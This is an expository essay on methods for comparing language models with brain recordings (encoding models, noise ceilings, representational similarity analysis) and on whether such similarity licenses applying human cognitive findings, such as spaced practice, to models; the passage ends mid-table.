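# Whether similarity between brains and language models justifies applying findings about human cognition to the models

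## What is measured when a model is compared with a brain

Neuroscientists compare artificial neural networks with brains by giving both the same material, usually sentences or pictures, and checking how closely the activity inside the network tracks the activity inside people's heads. The practice took hold in the study of vision and has since spread to hearing and language. Brain alignment, in what follows, means any measured match of this kind. (It has nothing to do with whether an AI system has good values, which is what "alignment" usually means in AI safety.)

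A researcher might scan a woman's brain while she listens to a story, then run a language model on the transcript. Suppose the model's activity predicts, well above chance, how parts of her brain respond to sentences that weren't used to fit the prediction. People remember a lesson better when they spread their practice over several days, but the similarity in activity doesn't by itself show that the model would also learn better from spaced practice. That inference tends to conflate three claims: that the model and the brain carry similar information, that they compute it by similar means, and that they generalize alike, meaning that they behave alike on inputs and tasks unlike those they learned from. The researcher's measurement is much stronger evidence for some of these claims than for others.

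### The recordings and the activations

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, which changes when nearby neurons become more active. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, a few millimetres on a side, and images them all about every two seconds. The blood response lags the neural activity by several seconds, so fMRI locates activity well but times it poorly. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields of neural currents from outside the skull, millisecond by millisecond, but leaves their exact source uncertain. Electrocorticography (ECoG) measures both location and timing well because surgeons lay the electrodes directly on the brain. But the volunteers are patients, typically in treatment for epilepsy, and there are few of them. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language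 models with brains, and its ECoG data came from five people reading 52 sentences.

Activity in a model can be measured much more cleanly than activity in a brain. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. The numbers at a given layer are the activations of its units, and a researcher can record them all, without noise, as often as she likes. At the bottom, in layer 0, the list for a word is fixed, so "bank" gets the same numbers beside a river as beside a loan. Such representations are called static, and older sets of word vectors such as GloVe contain only these. In higher layers the lists also reflect the surrounding words, which makes them contextual. If static vectors alone would produce most of a brain score, the score tells us little about how the model combines words. *Cross-lingual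 brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) therefore predicts fMRI activity in 416 brain regions from layer 0 and layer 12 separately and then, for English, from both together.

Researchers also choose which part of the brain to predict. For language, they usually pick the language network, a set of frontal and temporal areas on the left side of the brain in most people. *The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) reviews evidence that these areas respond to speech, writing and sign, that damage to them causes aphasia, and that they are distinct from the systems people use for reasoning. Because their exact position differs from person to person, researchers find them in each individual with a "localizer", a few minutes of scanning during which the person reads sentences and lists of pronounceable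 non-words. They keep the voxels that respond more to the sentences. *The Extended Language Network* (Wolna, Wright and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 772 adults and found 17 further areas that respond to both written and spoken language, but the language-selective areas outside the core fill less than 5% of the brain's grey matter.

Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, call the procedure for locating the language network circular, since it defines the network by its response to language and then tests the same regions for language selectivity. Wolna and colleagues' design partly answers this objection, because 489 of their participants also did a hard spatial memory task with no language in it, and most of the areas responded more strongly to language than to that task. The dispute matters little for brain scores, because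 the localizer at least finds places where language reliably drives the signal. But a score from those places applies only to them, so if the network really is distinct from the systems for reasoning, a good match there gives no information about those systems.

### Encoding models

An encoding model is a regression, usually linear, that predicts brain responses from a model's activations. The fMRI version goes roughly as follows in the tutorial by Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*:

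1. Put the activations in a table X, with one row per stimulus (or moment of the story) and one column per unit. Add copies of the columns delayed by two, four, six and eight seconds, so that the regression can find each voxel's own lag.
2. Put one voxel's responses to the same stimuli in a column y.
3. Set some stimuli aside. On the rest, compute the weights w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.
4. Multiply the activations for the held-out stimuli by w, and correlate the predicted responses with the measured ones.
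5. Do the same for every other voxel, of which a typical scan has about 100,000.

In step 3, Xᵀy measures how strongly each unit varies with the voxel, and the inverse of XᵀX divides the credit among units that vary together. The term λI is the "ridge" penalty, which pulls all the weights towards zero. It is needed because models have so many units. GPT-2 XL, the best predictor in Schrimpf and colleagues' comparison, has 1,600 units per layer, while the larger of their two fMRI reading experiments has 384 sentences. With more units than sentences, a regression without a penalty can fit the training responses perfectly, including their noise, without predicting new ones. Researchers choose λ by testing a range of values on the training data, such as 0.0001 to 10,000 in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026).

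The correlation in step 4, averaged over voxels, is called neural predictivity or the brain score. Schrimpf and colleagues fitted their regressions on 80% of the stimuli and tested them on the other 20%, rotating through five such splits. They took medians over voxels and then over people, and reported the score of each model's best layer. The choice of held-out stimuli greatly affects the score, and Hadidi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, trace some influential results to that choice.

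A good score on properly held-out data shows only that, in Dupré la Tour and colleagues' wording, *some* information in the features is also present in the brain activity. It may not be the information the researchers had in mind. In their example, they labelled the objects and actions in short film clips by meaning, and those labels predicted voxels in early visual areas, which respond to edges and motion rather than to categories. This happened because certain kinds of thing tend to move in certain ways. Once the researchers added a description of the motion to the same regression, the labels predicted only the areas that specialize in categories.

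### The noise ceiling

Raw correlations in this field look small partly because the recordings are noisy. A voxel responds differently when the same sentence is played twice. No model of the stimulus can predict this difference, so even a perfect model could not score above a limit called the noise ceiling. Researchers divide the raw correlation by this ceiling. If an encoding model correlates with a voxel at 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.4, they report 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%.

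The ceiling comes from a short argument, which *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) sets out in full. The best possible prediction is the voxel's average response to each stimulus over endless repetitions. Its correlation with the actual data is the square root of the share of variance that the stimulus drives. With signal variance S, noise variance N and n repetitions averaged together, this gives

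ceiling = √( S / (S + N/n) ).

The ceiling therefore depends on the dataset as well as the brain. If the signal variance S is 1 and the noise variance N is 5.25, one presentation gives a ceiling of 0.40, and averaging ten presentations gives 0.81. A model that reaches half the ceiling would score 0.20 on the first dataset and about 0.40 on the second, so raw scores from different experiments aren't directly comparable.

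There is a trap in the square root. To estimate the reliable share of the variance, researchers commonly split the repetitions into two halves and correlate them, then correct for the halves being noisier than the whole (a correlation of r between halves becomes 2r / (1 + r)). The result looks like a correlation. It is in fact a share of variance, and the ceiling on correlation is its square root. van Bree and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, searched the literature and concluded that forgetting the root is the most common practice. The error makes the ceiling too low and the models too good. Here is what a raw correlation of 0.2 and a "ceiling" of 0.4 can amount to:

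| What the 0.4 is | Share of the best possible correlation | Share of the explainable variance |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible correlation | 0.2 / 0.4 = 50% | 0.04 / 0.16 = 25% |
| Corrected split-half reliability | 0.2 / 0.63 = 32% | 0.04 / 0.4 = 10% |

Correlation and explained variance are also sometimes confused. The paper on *TRIBE* (2025), a system that predicts fMRI responses to films, reports a normalized correlation of 0.54 as 54% of explainable variance, but squaring the correlation gives about 30%. Other groups keep the two measures separate. For example, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) divides correlations by the noise ceiling and variances by its square.

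When each person hears the material only once, researchers can't estimate the ceiling by comparing repetitions, so they have to use other people's recordings. Schrimpf and colleagues predicted one participant's recordings from those of the others and extrapolated to an infinite number of others. They got ceilings of 0.32 and 0.20 for their two fMRI datasets and 0.17 for ECoG, compared with 0.82 for recordings from single cells in a monkey's visual cortex. A model at 100% of the 0.32 ceiling accounts for about a tenth of the variance in the recordings. The rest may be scanner noise, or thoughts and moods that no analysis of the sentence could recover.

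Those ceilings may also be too low. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, including Schrimpf, 2026) derives how the common estimators behave and checks the results on simulated data, where the true ceiling is known. When the repetitions come from different people, whose brains express the same signal in different places, all of these estimators tend to be too low. The extrapolation is also flawed, because it assumes that adding people quickly stops helping and ignores that a regression with more predictors overfits more. Maier and colleagues suggest these low estimates as a reason why models so often score above the ceiling, which should not happen if the ceiling is correct. Noise can also cause this; *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello and colleagues, 2023) reports normalized correlations above 1 in some voxels. Maier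 and colleagues tested pictures and a television episode, not language, but the mathematics does not depend on the stimulus. They recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the normalized one, so the 50% above would become "somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5".

### Representational similarity analysis

The other main method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), involves no fitting. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes how RSA makes a table of the distances between each system's responses to pairs of stimuli and then compares the tables. For example, the stimuli could be three sentences: A, "The dog chased the cat"; B, "The puppy ran after the kitten"; and C, "The bank raised its rates".

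| Pair | Distance in the model | Distance in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A–C | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B–C | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two columns correlate at about 0.95. In both systems, the animal sentences are close together and the bank sentence is far from them. Three pairs are far too few to make the correlation reliable, and correlating the ranks instead of the values lowers it to 0.5. A set of 384 sentences would give 73,536 pairs.

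RSA doesn't require matching the parts of one system to the parts of another. This let Kriegeskorte and coworkers compare people in a scanner with monkeys that had electrodes in single neurons. *Representational maps in the brain* describes this early application. But RSA discards information about which unit does what. Rotating a system's activity turns every unit into a blend of the old ones without changing any of the distances that RSA compares.

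Encoding models miss other differences between a language model and a brain. The linear map can stretch or shrink directions in the language model's activations and mix units freely, so a feature that accounts for little of the activity can account for much of the prediction. The ridge penalty discourages this but doesn't rule it out. The map also runs only from model to brain, so features that the model represents and the brain doesn't get weights near zero and don't lower the prediction score.

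### Four strengths of similarity

"The model is like the brain" can therefore mean at least four things, and two toy systems help to distinguish them. The first system has two units, one whose activity tracks the length of a word and one whose activity tracks how common the word is.

Suppose the second system has the same two units, except that the unit for commonness varies a hundredth as much. Both systems hold the same information, and a linear readout can recover length and commonness from either. This is the weakest claim, *same information decodable*. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines it exactly as the condition that, given one representation, the other adds no information about the input. A successful encoding model supports this claim only for some of the information and only in one direction.

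But the distances in those two systems differ greatly, because in the second they depend almost entirely on length. Two systems with the same geometry could not differ in this way, and RSA tests whether the geometry is the same. Geometry also matters for what can be decoded. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular similarity measures in effect measure how much linear readouts from the two systems would agree on average.

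If the second system's units instead track length *plus* commonness and length *minus* commonness, every distance grows by the same factor, so RSA returns a perfect score even though no unit in one system behaves like any unit in the other. *Same unit tuning* requires individual units to behave alike. There is some evidence of this between networks and brains. The edge-detecting cells of early visual cortex have close counterparts in the early layers of networks trained only on later tasks, which *Contravariance Theory* (2026) takes as a starting point. For language models the evidence is mixed. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) indicates that individual units carry some information that distances miss, but that some rotation of the axes always does better. Comparing how well models match brains at this level with how well brains match each other requires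 a separate measurement.

Finally, let the two systems agree unit for unit, where one finds a word's length by counting its letters and the other looks it up in a stored list. Their activity is identical for every word on the list. Give them a word that isn't there and they part ways. *Same mechanism* is the claim that the two get their results by the same steps, and it's the one that would say most about new cases. (The ladder is not perfectly nested. Two networks could run the same procedure in rotated coordinates, with no matching units at all.)

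A model can predict brain activity without sharing the mechanism that produces it. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes models trained only on text that predict activity in the auditory cortex. Longer written words tend to have more sounds when spoken, and the models track the number of letters. When Toneva's group disrupted a model's information about word length, it could no longer predict the auditory cortex. The group caught this because the auditory cortex is comparatively well understood. The language network is less well understood, so a similar error there would be harder to catch.

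Even in small networks under controlled conditions, similarity scores can fail to reflect how much computation the networks share. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), researchers trained many networks to output two features each, one often harder than the other, and compared the networks using representational similarity analysis (RSA). Ideally, the scores would rise with the number of tasks two networks share. They did not do so cleanly, because the networks' internal activity overrepresented some features relative to others that they computed just as well. *Representation biases* (2025) raises the same concern about brains, since two people's recordings might match closely while only some of their computations do.

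### Processing is not learning

All of these measurements are taken after the system has learned what it needs for the task. In Schrimpf and colleagues' largest dataset, adults who had known how to read for years looked at each sentence for four seconds. The language model's weights stayed frozen throughout, and only the regression was trained.

Some studies have scanned children. *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization* reports reliable responses to language in both the frontal and temporal areas of four- to six-year-olds, and *The emergence of the language system in the toddler brain* looks for the network in toddlers. These scans come closer to measuring development, but each still captures how a child of a given age processes speech, and researchers have to infer the change from one age to the next. Schrimpf and colleagues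 compare training a model to a child's development, and engineers' search for better architectures to evolution, but they present this as speculation, and their data could not test it.

To help show whether findings about spaced practice in people apply to a language model, a study would have to follow both a person and a model as they learn. It would record the person's brain activity before, during and after a course of lessons, save the model at matching points in its training, and vary the schedule for both. A brain score taken only at the end would be the same whether the person had crammed or spaced out the lessons, as long as she ended up knowing the same things in the same way.

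## The argument from similar activity to shared findings

Brain scores don't measure whether a language model benefits from spaced practice, so anyone who infers this from a brain score has to argue for it. Versions of the argument appear in online debates about the dangers of AI, usually from people who think language models are more human than they look. Some neuroscientists defend the first half of the argument in print.

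### Are language models alien?

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a forum post, gives ten reasons to fear artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general ability that lets people do astrophysics even though they didn't evolve to do it. Commenters disagreed about how much such a system's thinking would differ from a human's. One side argued that human plans are shaped by human biology and culture, which a large neural network lacks, so its plans should differ from any person's far more than two people's plans differ from each other.

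A commenter who had held since 2015 that brains and deep learning systems are essentially the same replied that language models aren't alien at all. On this view, a language model and the brain's language areas learn from much the same data, with much the same goal of predicting what comes next, so they arrive at the same internal representations and even the same biases. The model also trains on human writing, and a network trained on the output of other networks, in this case human brains, comes to copy them.

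An opponent answered that this argument would also apply to an ideal predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. (The mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out the theory of this predictor, but nobody could build it.) It would learn from the same data with the same goal, but nobody would expect it to think like a person. The opponent wanted to know whether the concepts inside a language model have counterparts in human thought, and how closely they match. After skimming the studies that the other side cited, the opponent judged that most of them either didn't claim enough to settle this question or didn't justify what they claimed.

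The ideal predictor is a good objection to inferring similar minds from similar training. It's a weaker objection to inferring them from measured similarity to the brain, because the ideal predictor might not show any. So the dispute depends on what the brain studies can establish.

The defender of convergence then conceded that matching representations wouldn't give an AI human values, just as they don't give people one another's values. Two agents could share the same picture of the world, want different things, and end up killing each other. This concession matters more for AI safety than the rest of the exchange. The defender still hoped that a model trained on human thought absorbs plans and value judgements along with everything else, and that developers can steer this by choosing the data. That may be right, but it's a claim about training data, and evidence for it doesn't have to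 come from brain scans.

In another thread, a participant listed about fifteen papers that compare brains with language models, and said that no single paper was decisive but the evidence from dozens of them together was persuasive. Another participant replied that the papers concern the parts of the brain that process language, whereas the original question was about everything a person can do with a problem, including stopping to think and looking things up. They settled on "somewhat alien". In a third thread, a sceptic said the match would become interesting if it were good enough to reconstruct one system's activity from the other's without losing any of its function, for a concept that matters to AI alignment. A correlation at half the noise ceiling is far below that standard.

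Some AI alignment researchers have another reason to care whether findings about humans apply to AI. Shard theory, as Filan (2023) introduced it in an interview with Quintin Pope, one of its leading researchers, focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. If the two have a lot in common, how children come to care about other people is evidence about how an AI might do so. If they don't, children's development is still a source of ideas to test.

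### The neuroscientists' version

Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, make a fuller case than anyone in the forum threads. They think language models work so well because of two principles that brains also follow. First, the models represent every kind of linguistic structure, from sounds to meanings, in one space, as patterns spread over many units, a scheme neuroscientists call a population code. Second, they learn the statistics of language, rather than a set of rules, by predicting the next word from context.

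Part of their evidence comes from electrodes in the brains of patients. In one study they review, researchers ran about 100 hours of natural conversation through Whisper, a speech-to-text model. Whisper's activations predicted the brain recordings far better than the categories linguists use, such as phonemes and parts of speech. Nobody had given Whisper those categories, though researchers can partly recover them from its activations. In another study, pairs of patients talked face to face while electrodes recorded from both. The researchers used GPT-2's activations to find the content of each word in the speaker's brain just before the speaker said it, and in the listener's brain afterward.

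Nastase and colleagues argue that brains and language models have converged on the same format, a distributed, high-dimensional code, for the same learning problem. But they say that a good fit does not, on its own, show that the brain has a similar architecture or algorithm, and they note that language models differ substantially from brains in their circuits, learning rule, objective and training data.

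That claim is reasonable and fairly modest, since two spreadsheets can share a layout and contain different formulas. They go further in their conclusion, where they attribute the models' success to "the same computational principles that govern biological brains" and suggest using the models as "animal models" for human language. Other evidence can support some of this. For example, models learning to predict the next token seem to acquire the structures of speech and language in an order similar to children's. But the electrode studies support only the narrower claim.

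They also have an argument that doesn't depend on similarity. Language models learn grammar although nobody builds it into them, which is good evidence against the claim that no learner could. It is weaker evidence that children learn grammar this way, because a person would need thousands of years to read a recent GPT model's training text. Nastase and colleagues do point to work suggesting that some syntax may be learnable from the amount of language a child encounters.

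Another common way to describe the match is as a kind of convergent evolution, as *Alignment between Brains and AI* does in comparing 630 language and vision models with fMRI data. The analogy is apt, but it doesn't help the argument much. Birds and bats both evolved wings, and the same aerodynamics apply to both, but a bird's wing is covered in feathers while a bat's is skin stretched between very long fingers, so findings about how birds moult their feathers don't apply to bats.

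### The argument in steps

Here is the whole argument, for some finding F about people, with what each step needs:

1. **A language model's activity predicts how people's brains respond to sentences.** This needs test sentences that are really new to the regression, and a score that simpler properties of the sentences, such as their length, couldn't produce. (Reanalyses have found that some influential scores fail here.)
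2. **So the model and the brain represent the sentences alike.** This needs the information that does the predicting to be a large part of what each system represents, which a good score doesn't guarantee.
3. **So they compute those representations by similar means.** This needs there to be few ways of getting from sentences to such representations. If there are many, the shared result says little about the method.
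4. **So they learn and generalize alike.** This needs the two systems to have similar ways of changing with experience, or for the differences not to matter.
5. **So F holds of the model.** This needs F to depend only on things the two systems share.

Two systems can share a mechanism without learning in similar ways, but it is easy to move from one claim to the other without noticing, because how a system works seems to include how it learns. One of the forum commenters gave the example of an ordinary computer program that adds large numbers by the column method children learn at school. The program shares a mechanism with the child in the fullest sense, but it never learned the method, so it makes no sense to ask whether it would have learned better with practice spread over a fortnight. Language models do learn, so they are a less extreme case. Still, Nastase and colleagues list the learning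 rule, objective and training data among the differences between brains and models, and those are the things most likely to determine how a system learns.

The last step can fail even when all the others hold. Suppose spacing helps people partly because of something that happens to memories during sleep. A language model could then represent sentences as people do, by the same means, and learn from each example much as people do, yet gain less from spacing because it doesn't sleep. The forum concession about values concerns the same kind of failure, because human values depend on what people want as well as on how they represent the world.

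Each inference also lowers confidence in the conclusion. If each of the four were 80% reliable given the ones before it, all four would hold with a probability of about 0.41, which is much lower than a quick reading of the steps suggests. F might still be true of the model for reasons unrelated to brains.

### Affirming the consequent

Guest and Martin (2023) put the middle of this argument into formal logic in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*. P is "the model correlates with human behaviour or brain data", and Q is "the model does what humans do". Many papers can be read as reasoning that P implies Q and P is true, so Q is true. This reasoning is logically valid, but the premise that P implies Q is a problem, and Guest and Martin argue that researchers don't really believe it.

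Vision models that correlate well with human data can misclassify a photo of a panda as a gibbon after a change to the pixels that no person would notice. This couldn't happen if correlating with human data implied doing what humans do. Researchers respond that the model needs better training or more human-like parts, not that it never correlated with human data. So they accept, at least when a model fails, that it can correlate with human data without doing what humans do, and they should accept the same when a model succeeds.

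Researchers do have reason to believe the converse, that Q implies P, since a model that does what brains do should correlate with them. But this implication and P together don't establish whether Q is true. Inferring Q from them is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* gives the example of Socrates, who is always in a foul mood when he rises early. Finding him in a foul mood doesn't prove that he rose early, since his mood may have another cause.

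For brains and models, the other reasons come from multiple realizability, the idea that different mechanisms can carry out the same function. Guest and Martin illustrate it with two mantelpiece clocks that look alike and tell the same time, one run by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Taking the digital clock apart would not teach anyone about the other's gears. They also use the clocks to show how an argument from analogy goes wrong. Someone could argue that because both clocks display the time and the clockwork one needs winding, the digital one needs winding too.

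The clock comparison also applies to brain scores, which compare what happens inside the two systems, because the clocks match on the inside as well as the outside. The digital clock counts the minutes since noon, and the angle of the clockwork's hour wheel rises in proportion to the same minutes. A regression from the count to the angle, fitted on the morning and tested in the evening, would score almost perfectly because both clocks keep track of the time. Winding would still be irrelevant to the digital clock. The worry is that brain scores likewise pick up only the fact that language models and brains keep track of the same properties of sentences.

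Guest and Martin also ask what the shared mechanism is supposed to be. If it's only that both systems transform their input nonlinearly, the claim is true but explains nothing, because it covers everything the brain does. They say it remains to be seen whether brains and artificial networks belong to one family of "direct-fit" models, as Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein had suggested. The 2026 version is more specific because it includes claims about the geometry of the code, but a milder form of the objection still applies. Population codes are found nearly everywhere in the brain, including in areas that have nothing to do with language, so sharing one doesn't narrow down the mechanism very far.

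### A probability instead of a proof

An obvious reply is that science isn't deductive. Bayesian Spectacles argues that most situations in life call for learning from experience rather than deduction, and uses Socrates as an example. If he is usually cheerful but always in a foul mood when he gets up early, his foul mood makes it more likely that he got up early. Similarly, if models with brain-like mechanisms always correlate with brains, finding a correlation should make brain-like mechanisms more likely. Guest and Martin don't quite deny this. They say in a footnote that they don't advocate deductive rules for inductive problems, and they allow inference to the best explanation, which has the same form as affirming the consequent. They add that inference to the best explanation only works when there are good explanations to choose from, and that probabilistic inference faces the same constraints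 as deductive inference.

How much more likely depends on how often the correlation would appear *without* a shared mechanism. Call the shared-mechanism hypothesis S and the evidence E. Bayes' rule gives

P(S | E) = P(E | S) P(S) / [ P(E | S) P(S) + P(E | not S) P(not S) ].

Suppose that before seeing any scans, a researcher gives S a probability of 0.2. She thinks a model with the brain's mechanism would get a good brain score 90% of the time, and a model with some other mechanism 70% of the time, because any decent model of language picks up the same regularities. All of these numbers are invented. A good score then gives

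0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.74 ≈ 0.24.

She has learned something, but hardly enough to change what she does.

Now suppose that she designs a sharper test. Just as made-up words would separate a system that counts letters from one that looks lengths up in a list, she would need sentences for which the rival mechanisms predict different brain responses. Such a test is harder to pass even for a model that has the right mechanism, say 60% of the time, because the recordings are noisy and she may have got the details wrong. But a model with the wrong mechanism passes only 10% of the time. Here are the results for both tests, starting from 0.2 each time:

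| Test | Passes if mechanism is shared | Passes if it isn't | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good brain score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Sharper test | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The sharper test is much more informative when a model passes, although a good model is less likely to pass it. The ordinary brain score is mostly informative when a model fails. This fits Guest and Martin's logic, in which the absence of P counts against Q if Q implies P. That inference is valid, but researchers seldom get to publish it.

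Ten independent studies, each providing the same modest evidence as an ordinary brain score, would raise the probability from 0.2 to about 0.76. This is why accumulated evidence, like the dozens of papers that moved the forum participant, feels convincing. But the studies probably aren't independent. Suppose that 70% of the models with a different mechanism have picked up the regularities that drive brain scores and always pass, while the other 30% always fail. Suppose also that 90% of the brain-like models always pass and 10% always fail. Further studies of a given model then add nothing to the first, so ten successes raise the probability only to 0.24. Reality is presumably somewhere between these cases, but more studies of the same kind help much less than a few studies that could separate the hypotheses. Nastase and colleagues similarly say that stronger claims need experiments designed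 to tell competing models apart.

The main disagreement, then, is about the 0.7. Anyone who thinks that many different mechanisms would match the brain this well will put it near 0.9, and the evidence will hardly change their estimate. Those who think the structure of language forces capable learners into the same solution will put it lower, perhaps much lower. Some theorems on convergence bear on this, as do experiments that test whether changing one feature of a model lowers its score. Guest and Martin's remark about constraints on probabilistic inference applies here, because the formula works with any numbers, and researchers don't yet know enough about the brain's mechanisms, or the alternatives, to choose those numbers with much confidence.

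Correlations between brain and model activity probably give at least some evidence of a shared mechanism. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, examines a stricter rule for AI behaviour, which some scientists recommend because people attribute minds too readily. Under this rule, behaviour gives no evidence of a cognitive ability unless some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. Rushing restates the rule in terms of credences, or degrees of belief. If the same rule held for brain scores, a model with the brain's mechanism would have to be exactly as likely to match the brain as a model without it. That is hard to believe, and a small difference in likelihood is much more plausible.

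### Rats, mice and people

Biologists have long faced a version of this problem, because they test substances on animals to learn about humans. The philosopher Daniel Steel wrote *Across the Boundaries* (2008) about when such inferences are justified. Trott reviews the book with language models in mind in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. He notes that cognitive scientists often discuss using language models as "model organisms" for the human mind, but much less often discuss which inferences this would allow.

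The simplest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a finding carries over unless there's a reason to think it doesn't. Trott points out the odd consequence that the less people know about two populations, the more freely they may extrapolate between them, because they know of fewer differences. Some of the forum debate is about this default. One commenter wanted the burden of proof to fall on whoever says that a neural network will be human enough for things to go well, but on Steel's account it's hard to see why ignorance should favour either side.

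The natural alternative is to check first that the same mechanism operates in both populations. This leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. People test a substance on rats because they can't test it on humans. But to know that rats are a good stand-in, it seems they would have to know how the substance works in humans, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need to test it on rats. According to *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal extrapolation, any solution to this problem has to work even when there are relevant differences between the animal and the human, and with only limited information about the human.

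Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the chain of causes in the animal, then compare it with the human chain only at the links where the two are likely to differ in a way that matters. If any difference at an earlier link would also show up at a later one, they only need to compare the later one.

His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that some moulds produce. It causes cancer in rats but not, as far as researchers found, in mice. People exposed to it get more cancer, but that's only a correlation, and testing it on people would be unethical. The species were likely to differ in metabolism, since how the body breaks down a substance often determines whether it causes cancer. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans didn't. In rat liver cells, the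 remaining poison bound to the DNA and produced a particular mutation, and the same mutation appeared in human cells in the laboratory. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model for humans without tracing the whole process in a living person.

Russo (2009) states the theorem behind this in *Comparative process tracing*. If X increases Y in rats, the different pathways from X to Y in rats don't have opposing effects, and in at least some humans nothing blocks the mechanism, then X also increases Y in humans. Russo objects that this is not enough, because the theorem establishes a causal effect in humans but not the mechanism, and several mechanisms can produce the same pattern of effects. The theorem is still useful for carrying over findings, because it suggests that someone can transfer F by checking the links that F depends on, without first showing that the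 two systems work alike in general.

A brain score is poorly suited to this kind of check because it measures how well a whole pattern fits, whereas process tracing tests particular links. For example, one explanation of why spaced practice helps people is that they half forget the lesson between sessions, so recalling it takes effort, and the effort strengthens the memory. Forgetting is the obvious place to look for a difference, because time alone doesn't change a language model's weights. A model can half forget a lesson only if it trains on something else in the meantime. To carry the finding over, a researcher would have to test the model itself, because scans of adults reading sentences don't show whether other training weakens the lesson, or whether a weakened lesson then produces a larger or more lasting change when the model trains on it again.

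The roles here are the reverse of those in the aflatoxin case, because humans are the well-studied population and the language model is the target. Researchers can train a small model on two schedules and compare them without ethical approval, so for many findings they can test the model directly and the circle hardly arises. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends direct testing in the other direction too. It says that researchers who find a mechanism inside a model and suspect it exists elsewhere should treat it as a hypothesis to test in the outside domain, not as a replacement for testing there.

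The same circularity arises for systems that nobody can test yet. Alignment researchers face it when they look to human development for hints about how a future AI might acquire values. They can't examine that AI, and applying results from today's models to it is also an extrapolation. Evidence from humans and from current models may still be useful, but its usefulness depends on knowing which links are likely to change.

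Further training can also change whether a human finding holds of a model. Steel describes a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project allowed two rice harvests a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone benefited. Then landowners needed to harvest faster, so they rented machines instead of hiring labourers, and stopped holding the feasts and paying the bonuses that had kept labourers loyal. Someone who had understood the village economy perfectly before the project would have predicted the outcome badly, because the project changed how the economy worked. Developers can likewise change how a model works when they take one that has learned to predict text and train it to follow instructions or to solve problems for a reward. Even if a human finding held of the original model, and for the same reasons as in people, researchers would have to check it again after this training.

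## Predicting brain responses to language

Much of the confidence that language models predict brain responses goes back to Schrimpf and colleagues, who compared 43 models with three sets of recordings: fMRI from people reading short passages, ECoG from people reading separate sentences, and fMRI from people listening to stories about five minutes long. GPT-2 XL came close to 100% of the noise ceiling on the passages and the sentences, but reached only 32% on the stories. Static word vectors such as GloVe did poorly on all three.

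Models that were better at predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles had higher brain scores, with an average correlation of 0.44 across the datasets. Skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, didn't correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took these results as strong evidence that the goal of the brain's language system is also prediction.

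Even before training, when its weights were still random numbers, GPT-2 XL reached about 51% of the ceiling, averaged over the datasets. Random vectors of the same size, one per word, stayed below 15%. GPT-2 XL is a transformer, like nearly all current language models, and this result suggested that the transformer architecture might do something brain-like before it has seen any text.

In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) recorded brain activity from nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. The vector for a word predicted brain activity up to two seconds before the speaker began to say it, and did so better when the word was easy to guess. They concluded that brains and language models both continually predict the next word, compare the prediction with the word that arrives,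 and represent words in context.

If these interpretations are right, brain scores are evidence that the model and the brain share a goal as well as information, and perhaps some of the mechanisms for reaching that goal.

### What the neighbouring sentences give away

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* reanalyzes the same three datasets, which come from ten people for the passages, five for the sentences and five for the stories. Its main criticism is of how the earlier researchers chose their test data.

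Each passage has three or four sentences on one topic, and the participants read them eight seconds apart. A shuffled split picks test sentences at random, so a regression might train on the first and third sentences of a passage and then predict the second. A contiguous split holds out whole passages. Brain responses close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the words, such as slow drifts in the signal. With a shuffled split, a regression can therefore do well on the second sentence just by predicting a response between those to the first and third.

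To find out how far this alone could go, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that knows nothing about language. It knows only which sentences are neighbours. Every sentence in the dataset gets its own column, with a 1 in that column and 0 everywhere else, and the researchers then blur the numbers within each passage. For a four-sentence passage, the result might look like this (the numbers are only for illustration):

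| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | All other columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
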